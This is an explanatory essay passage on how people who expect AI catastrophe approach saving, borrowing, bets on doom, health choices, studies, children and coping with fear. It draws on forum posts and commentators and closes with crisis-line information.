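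The difference is large for people with very high incomes, who pay a top income tax rate of 37 percent. With the penalty, they lose 47 percent of any gains they withdraw early from a Roth account, compared with 23.8 percent in a taxable account, so a dollar of gains in the taxable account is worth 44 percent more. However, in 2026 a single person reaches the 37 percent rate only above about $640,000 of taxable income. Another commenter asked why anyone whose investments had soared would need to empty the account at once, since a small part of it would cover their living costs. The first commenter answered that they might want to spend the money on others, such as by paying for labour and computing power.

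The traditional account also works less well for someone who can't wait five years after converting. Horan (2004), in *Breakeven holding periods for tax advantaged savings accounts with early withdrawal penalties*, calculated how long money must stay in a traditional account before the tax advantages outweigh the 10 percent penalty. Under 2003 tax rates, with an 8 percent return and a constant 25 percent tax rate, it took 15.5 years. For someone whose rate fell from 33 percent to 25 percent by withdrawal, it took only 2.8 years. A taxable account is therefore a reasonable choice for a worker who has ten-year timelines, expects a constant tax rate and may need the money suddenly.

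An employer's matching contribution can outweigh the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early. In the 24 percent tax bracket, a match of about 15 percent covers the penalty even if the worker withdraws everything immediately, provided that the plan allows it and the worker is entitled to keep the match. Many employers offer much more than that, and workers who turn it down because of AI are giving up money they could have had within a few years.

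### Debt

Someone who thinks saving for a doomed future is wasteful might also think it makes sense to borrow. Caplan (2026), an economist who thinks AI-driven extinction is a fantasy, remarked in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He argued that they would if they took their own view seriously.

The debt still falls due if the world survives. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz asked what someone who borrows until 2033 intends to do if 2033 arrives. If they mean to repay, they have to start preparing now, and they have gained very little to spend. He advised against large debts except a mortgage, which lets people borrow for a long time at a fixed and relatively low rate. But he warned that a house ties up money and makes it harder to move.

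Interest alone makes it a bad deal, in most cases, to borrow money because the world may end before the debt is repaid. Someone who borrows $20,000 at 12 percent, with no payments due for seven years, will then owe about $44,200. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that the world will have ended by then, they still expect to repay about $22,100 on average, which is more than they borrowed. Most lenders also want payments sooner. On an ordinary five-year loan at the same rate, the borrower pays $445 a month from the beginning and has repaid about $16,000 by the end of the third year. If the world ends then, they will have had the use of most of the money only briefly.

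Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the same incentives to infer the market's expectations. People who expect to be dead or very rich soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so if enough of them believed in short timelines, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Yet when they wrote, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is further away than many people on the forums think or financial markets are badly wrong. A pessimist who believes the markets are wrong could try to profit from the error, but might have to pay interest for years before prices move.

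### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the pessimist, who can't collect after winning. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface by then.

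Doubling money in 13 years requires a real return of about 5.5 percent a year, so Caplan saw the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the wager differed from any other loan. Another reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle it.

The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. If he could earn 2 percent above inflation elsewhere, he would have to put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35 percent to expect to come out ahead. But he wanted Caplan to win, and he explained that the bet was a joke about Caplan's habit of winning bets and his own habit of losing them, and did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

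In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted $250 from Caplan and promised to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date. The shorter period makes this loan much more expensive, and by the same calculation it pays off only for someone who puts the chance of doom above about 46 percent. In an earlier bet, another EA Forum user gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to repay the user twice that in real terms in January 2028 if he or his heirs are alive.

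A pessimist who is paid in advance can't enjoy the money if they set aside enough to repay the bet. If they spend it, the optimist has to worry about whether they can repay it. The stakes therefore tend to stay small, and refusing to bet is weak evidence that somebody doesn't believe in doom.

Economic growth is easier to bet on because both sides expect to be alive when the bet is settled. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. But they should want somewhat better odds, because they will collect only when the country is much richer and the money probably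 means less to them.

### Health

Money loses most of its value if AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, but good health loses its value only if AI kills everyone. If AI leads to much better medicine, people who live long enough to receive it may gain decades of life, so someone who dies early could lose more years than they would in a normal future.

A 35-year-old who would normally expect to live another 45 years might see a 25 percent chance of extinction in ten years, a 50 percent chance of a normal life and a 25 percent chance that medicine gives them another 100 years. On average they would have 50 years ahead of them, five more than if AI did not exist. The numbers are invented, but they show that a person can have a high p(doom) and still have good reason to wear a seat belt. Accidents, suicide and homicide cause more than half of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44, and someone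 who dies in a motorcycle crash this year cannot benefit from later medical advances.

Smoking can cause several kinds of harm well within a ten-year timeline. It raises the risk of a heart attack or stroke while a person is still smoking, and the risk of a heart attack drops sharply within a year or two of quitting. It also makes people short of breath, slows healing after surgery and damages the gums. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so its importance falls the most if timelines are short.

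A cure for cancer would not prevent most smoking deaths, though people joke that AI will cure cancer before their cigarettes kill them. Cancer accounts for only about a third of the roughly 480,000 deaths a year that US health authorities attribute to smoking. Most of the rest come from heart disease, stroke and lung disease. A cancer cure would not reopen a blocked artery, restore brain tissue killed by a stroke or rebuild the air sacs destroyed by emphysema. Future treatments might do all of these things, but a smoker who counts on them is betting on several cures and on living long enough to receive them.

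Doctors face a similar problem with very old patients, who may not live long enough to benefit from a treatment, so they ask how long the benefit takes to appear. Screening for colorectal cancer takes about ten years to prevent one death for every thousand people screened, while statins take about two and a half years to prevent one heart attack or stroke for every hundred people treated. Someone who expects extinction in ten years therefore has less reason to get screened but almost as much reason to take a statin. Exercise and sleep help even sooner, often making people feel better within weeks.

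Kaufman applied similar reasoning to problems with his wrists and other joints. He was a little more willing to live with them and put off treatment that would cause short-term discomfort, because he expected medicine to improve faster than it had in the past. That is sensible if the condition is stable and waiting does no permanent damage. It makes less sense for high blood pressure, which can injure the heart and kidneys for years without causing symptoms.

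## Warnings against reckless choices and responses to despair

### What an emergency justifies

Treating AI as an emergency can wreck people's lives even if they keep their savings. Some skip sleep, drop their friends and hobbies, and work until they collapse. Salamon (2022), a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, wrote in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that various people had told her they had put parts of normal life on hold because of AI. She thought they should first ask how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it.

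Skipping sleep or exercise, running up a credit card and calling in favours all borrow from the future. That can make sense for an emergency that will be over in five hours, but someone who wants to get the most done in a year should probably go to bed at the usual time. Suppose one person works 70 hours a week for a year and is then too burnt out to work for nine months, while a colleague works 45 hours a week throughout. After the first year, the overworked person has worked 56 percent more hours. After 21 months, the colleague is about 450 hours ahead and has probably made fewer mistakes.

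Salamon thought that whether to overwork depends more on knowing what to do than on how much time is left. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what to do, and may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Nobody has such clear instructions for preventing an AI catastrophe. She argued that people without them should protect whatever is useful in many situations, such as health, wide knowledge and friendships, because they can't tell yet what they will need. She had seen effective altruists burn themselves out on machine learning internships for the sake of AI safety, and thought the sacrifice wasn't worth it. She found overwork more defensible for the few people with a better plan than most, but had doubts even about them.

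She didn't think every drastic change was a bad sign. People who have nearly died sometimes drop obligations they never cared about, and fear of AI might have the same effect. She suggested checking whether the person is building up their long-term abilities or depleting them. By that test, the fear has probably helped someone who has started to exercise, settled a quarrel and taken up a difficult subject, but not someone who relies on stimulants, lives in a house nobody would want to live in and has no time to read a textbook. One reader admitted to finding emergencies attractive because they dictate every action and remove the awkward choices.

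### Living as if there were no tomorrow

Other people who expect doom are tempted to enjoy themselves while they can. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz argues that a normal life is worth living even for someone with a very high p(doom). His argument depends only partly on the chance that they survive.

He thought that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, and then starts to feel empty. He based this only on his own expectations, and he acknowledged that people differ. Many retired people enjoy themselves for decades, but they usually have an income, whereas someone running through their savings knows roughly when they will have to stop.

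Mowshowitz's point about admitting mistakes is more persuasive. People who have quit their jobs, spent their money and fallen out with their families over AI will find it very painful to conclude they were wrong, so they will be tempted not to. This applies at any p(doom), because even someone nearly certain should want to notice if the evidence changes. He also said that a healthy, solvent person can do more if a chance to help turns up. That matters to a researcher or a campaigner, but much less to someone who never expects one.

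Mowshowitz's cautionary example was Cate Hall, who had publicly admitted to being very wrong about an approaching doom. By his account, Hall readily conceded that the beliefs had made little physical sense. Mowshowitz had witnessed some of the episode himself and blamed an information cascade, in which people treat each other's confidence as evidence although few have checked anything. He also passed on another person's report of dozens of similar cases, but it is too vague to show how common they were. He warned that the same might be happening again, so someone whose friends all have short timelines has reason to ask how many of them worked out their estimates independently.

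Mowshowitz also thought it was a really bad idea to make irreversible choices to satisfy sceptics such as Caplan, who doubt that people who talk of doom but behave normally mean what they say.

### Jobs and degrees

Mowshowitz told readers not to abandon their jobs just yet, since earlier predictions about which jobs AI would take had turned out wrong. He also warned that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more capable, which he thought increased the danger. His advice to learn to code has dated. He reasoned that if AI wiped out the demand for programmers, people would have bigger problems. Less than three years later, a commenter on Barak's *You will be OK* (2025) advised students who asked for guidance against taking entry-level software jobs.

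Leaving a degree is a harder decision, because students do most of the work before they see the benefit. The Point's *Dispatches from the present* describes a physics and mathematics graduate who trained in medicine to help people, then let himself be persuaded to drop out and do research on pandemics and AI. He came to estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next decade. A risk of that size reduces a medical degree's value to him personally very little, so his decision makes sense only if he can do much more good as a researcher than as a doctor.

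Younger students have asked whether there is any point in studying. In the comments on Mahajan's *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025), a 15-year-old wondered whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years, and an 18-year-old felt trapped in unhelpful university classes. Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works on alignment at OpenAI, urged Mahajan to keep going to lectures. He said that people who read advanced material on their own may skip the foundations and problem sets and gain only a superficial understanding. This is a good reason to study a subject properly, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the degree.

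The degree itself is mainly useful as insurance in case the future turns out to be normal. A student with one year left can finish it in that year, while a first-year student would have to commit several. A definite job offer is a much better reason to leave than a general feeling that time is short. Many universities grant a leave of absence, so a student can often try AI safety work for a year and return if it goes badly.

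Most people have no such job to go to. The young Indian doctor who answered *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* thought he lacked the mathematics for alignment research. He believed he could do more by explaining the risk to people with money and talent, and he didn't have to give up medicine for that.

Barak wrote *You will be OK* because the replies to Mahajan worried him. He argued that people who cannot affect the probability of doom should focus on the futures they can influence, take sensible precautions such as wearing a seat belt, and otherwise put the danger out of their minds. After complaints about the title, he explained that it was partly a prediction and partly a working assumption for everyday life.

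A commenter who works at MIRI replied that Barak had misunderstood what young people feared. Even if humanity survives, they can't tell whether AI will transform the economy in a few years or hardly change it for decades. Experts disagree, and few young people have enough money to hedge against every possibility. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of the worry. The criticism also applies to much of the other advice in this debate. Planning for futures in which one survives is sensible, but it doesn't help a student decide which of those futures to train for.

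### Children

Mowshowitz thought people should still have children, who make the world better "even if the world then ends". He would rather exist for a while than never exist. He made an exception only for the very few people uniquely placed to reduce the risk. He would not hide the danger from his own children, but he saw no use in telling them they might not grow up. Salamon worried that people who set aside their romantic and family hopes because of AI also lose touch with what they care about, though she called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* concludes that having children is probably good despite the risk, although its author wanted to think more before having any.

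Mowshowitz's argument won't persuade people who think it is wrong to have a child they expect to die young. But waiting has a downside too. One father on the EA Forum wrote that after his timelines shortened in 2020, he and his wife put off a second child indefinitely, although they both badly wanted one. By the time he wrote, they could already have had the child. A couple who wait five years may also find that they can no longer conceive, whereas they could offset five years of skipped pension contributions by saving more later.

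Some of the disagreement about whether to have children is about AI risk, since whether to hesitate depends a good deal on whether the danger is real. In the comments on *Mourning a life without AI*, one person complained that another had given an opinion on starting a family without first saying that they saw the risk very differently. The person who complained compared the situation to a man in medieval Norway hesitating to start a family because of the plague.

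### The case for living differently

CyrilB (2025) asked EA Forum users in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* whether they lived as though they and everyone they loved might die soon. One user wondered what living that way would look like.

In *Live like you only have 10 years left*, Rafael Ruiz describes a life of intense work, a great deal of reading and little time for pubs and weddings, which he finds trivial anyway. He believes the next few years may decide whether humanity gets abundance or extinction, and that people who understand this should hurry to influence the outcome. He was answering his friend Sarah, who had recommended working at the pace of AI but living at the old pace. If a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward to the couple's decades of happiness without an "unspoken countdown". She admits this is a form of denial, but thinks it protects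 her from impulsive decisions, because people who feel time is running out may spend money, have sex or get drunk in ways they later regret.

One commenter criticised Ruiz's approach because speed isn't the same as impact, and people working on hard problems need time to get feedback and correct their mistakes. Another, who knew mania from experience, recognised Ruiz's urgency, long hours, distance from ordinary social life and sense of having a special role in humanity's future. This commenter did not try to diagnose Ruiz, but warned that grandiose delusions are hard to tell from rational conclusions when the work seems critical to everyone's future. Someone who suddenly needs very little sleep and feels uniquely important should see a doctor, whatever they believe about AI. Ruiz has not given up on slow projects, as he is still working on a PhD.

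*Dying with Whimsy* recommends that readers have fun now by singing karaoke, taking the trip they have been putting off, spending money on things that improve their lives and wearing the cat ears they always wanted to wear. Its author used to believe in delaying gratification and never looking foolish, but now expects radical change within one to four years and puts the chance of doom at about 50 percent. In a footnote, the author warns against physical danger and anything else that might get readers killed in the short term, because things may still turn out fine.

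Most of this costs little and does no lasting harm, so it would be good advice for many people who never think about AI. Spending money is riskier, because the author allows that the change could take about ten years longer, and a person who budgets for two years could be broke for most of that time. The author also says they used to follow the rule "Don't burn bridges" too closely, though they make an exception for fields such as politics and law, where reputation matters a great deal. Mowshowitz's advice is better here, because old colleagues and employers are most useful to someone who needs a job after their predictions have failed.

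### Panic and deadlines

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that constant alarm makes people worse at preventing a catastrophe. Some of her volunteers get frustrated with protests, which start small and take a lot of cooperation, and would rather make a video that might go viral. They tell her she isn't taking the problem seriously, because her strategy needs several more years than they think are left. Elmore suspects that many people repeat "three years" to themselves as a limit on how long they will have to hold out. She says some are so burnt out that they can come to see an upside to dying. She wants them to live good lives while each doing a small part of a long campaign.

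A commenter asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that AI arrives very soon. Elmore questioned whether the people in a hurry were working on that possibility or just panicking. She has a point, because a slow plan can be the better bet even on short timelines. Suppose a long campaign would do three times as much good as a quick one, but only if it finishes before AI arrives. The long campaign is better in expectation unless the chance of running out of time is more than two in three. Elmore leads an organisation that depends on patient volunteers, so she has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she adds that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

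In 2025 Valentine, a longtime LessWrong writer, proposed that if 2028 arrived without doom, the community should consider whether old emotional wounds had drawn its members to frightening predictions. He suspected that ideas about AI spread on the forum partly because of how much doom they implied.

Several people objected to the date. One said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period, and that most people did not expect anything particularly terrible to have happened by 2028. Someone might give a 20 percent chance to catastrophe before 2028, 50 percent to the following ten years, and 30 percent to later or never. If they reach 2028 safely, the chance of "later or never" rises only to 37.5 percent, so they have little reason to relax. A safe 2028 would count much more heavily against the forecast of someone who had given 90 percent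 to catastrophe before then.

The same commenter agreed that the shortest timelines get too much publicity, and expected this to cause resentment when those predictions fail. But the commenter wasn't comfortable telling others to stop raising the alarm, because if AI does arrive soon, people have to act now to make any difference. Valentine had asked whether the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, really believed in its dates or had chosen them to frighten people. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that his estimate had since lengthened by about a year.

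Another reader wondered why anyone should wait until 2028 to calm down. This reader had taken about ten years to get over the despair of learning about the risk, and was now happier and more productive.

### Living with the fear

In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy describes interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has multiple sclerosis and isn't very worried about its later stages, because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". The interviewees said that everyone has to live with the prospect of death and that AI only makes it worse. Ozy protested that it would be upsetting to have five years left instead of the 47 in the actuarial tables. One reader added that people who take comfort in leaving work behind lose that comfort too if nobody is left to remember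 it.

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he gave three answers and predicted that they would help almost nobody. First, as a fiction writer, he considers the character driven mad by approaching doom a cliché, and he would be embarrassed to play it. Second, he thinks a story about the end of the world should be about the world, not his feelings. Third, he simply decides to stay sane. He describes his mind as holding a picture of what he is about to do, which feels like a prediction but works as a plan. Someone who keeps telling themselves that anybody would fall apart in their position may therefore be planning to fall apart.

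Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, said that similar advice had made him less melodramatic. A commenter objected that people also need to know what to do instead, since those whose sense of meaning depended on leaving a mark on the world may no longer know what a sane response would be. Another commenter described a friend with anorexia who credited her recovery to being asked whether she had considered not being anorexic, but the commenter thought the same question would be deeply unhelpful to more than 95 percent of people with the illness. Yudkowsky calls sanity "a skill issue", meaning that the problem may be solvable. A depressed reader could easily take the phrase as blame, although he says that medication will probably work better than clear thinking when the problem is brain chemistry.

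Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is more useful to people who can't just decide to feel better. Ruby compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness affects everyone, including Ruby's daughter, born the year before. The guide suggests a 3 or 5 percent chance that things go well. It advises readers to let fear and grief exist alongside other feelings instead of fighting them, and to get on with whatever is still good. Ruby asks whether someone who lost $999,000 of their million dollars in a fire would burn the last thousand.

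Ruby also warns against believing something false because it is comforting. Certainty of doom can be comforting because it ends the strain of not knowing, and because bad news hurts less when a person has no hope left to lose. Depression also makes predictions gloomier, so a p(doom) that rises during a bad month may reflect the person's mood more than the evidence. Ruby rejects Sarah's kind of denial and chooses to keep looking at the danger, while admitting that this will probably hurt. That may suit someone who works on AI risk, but a person who can do nothing about it loses very little by thinking about something else.

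Yudkowsky and Ruby both give advice from experience rather than describing tested treatments. Ruby borrowed from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value, and from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches them to tolerate distress. For people who can't stop thinking about doom, the guide recommends exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without the rituals they use to calm themselves. Clinical trials support these therapies for conditions such as depression, borderline personality disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, but they did not test Ruby's version or recruit people because they feared AI. Climate anxiety is the closest parallel psychologists have studied, and much of that research consists of surveys, which can show how common the distress is but not which advice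 relieves it.

Therapy can help even when a fear is reasonable. People with cancer have good cause to be afraid, and psychological treatment can still reduce their distress. A therapist doesn't need an opinion about AI to treat panic, insomnia or depression, so people whose distress began with fears about AI have good reason to seek professional help. Anyone who is thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line now, by calling or texting 988 in the United States or calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. Most other countries have similar services, and anyone in immediate danger should call their local emergency number.
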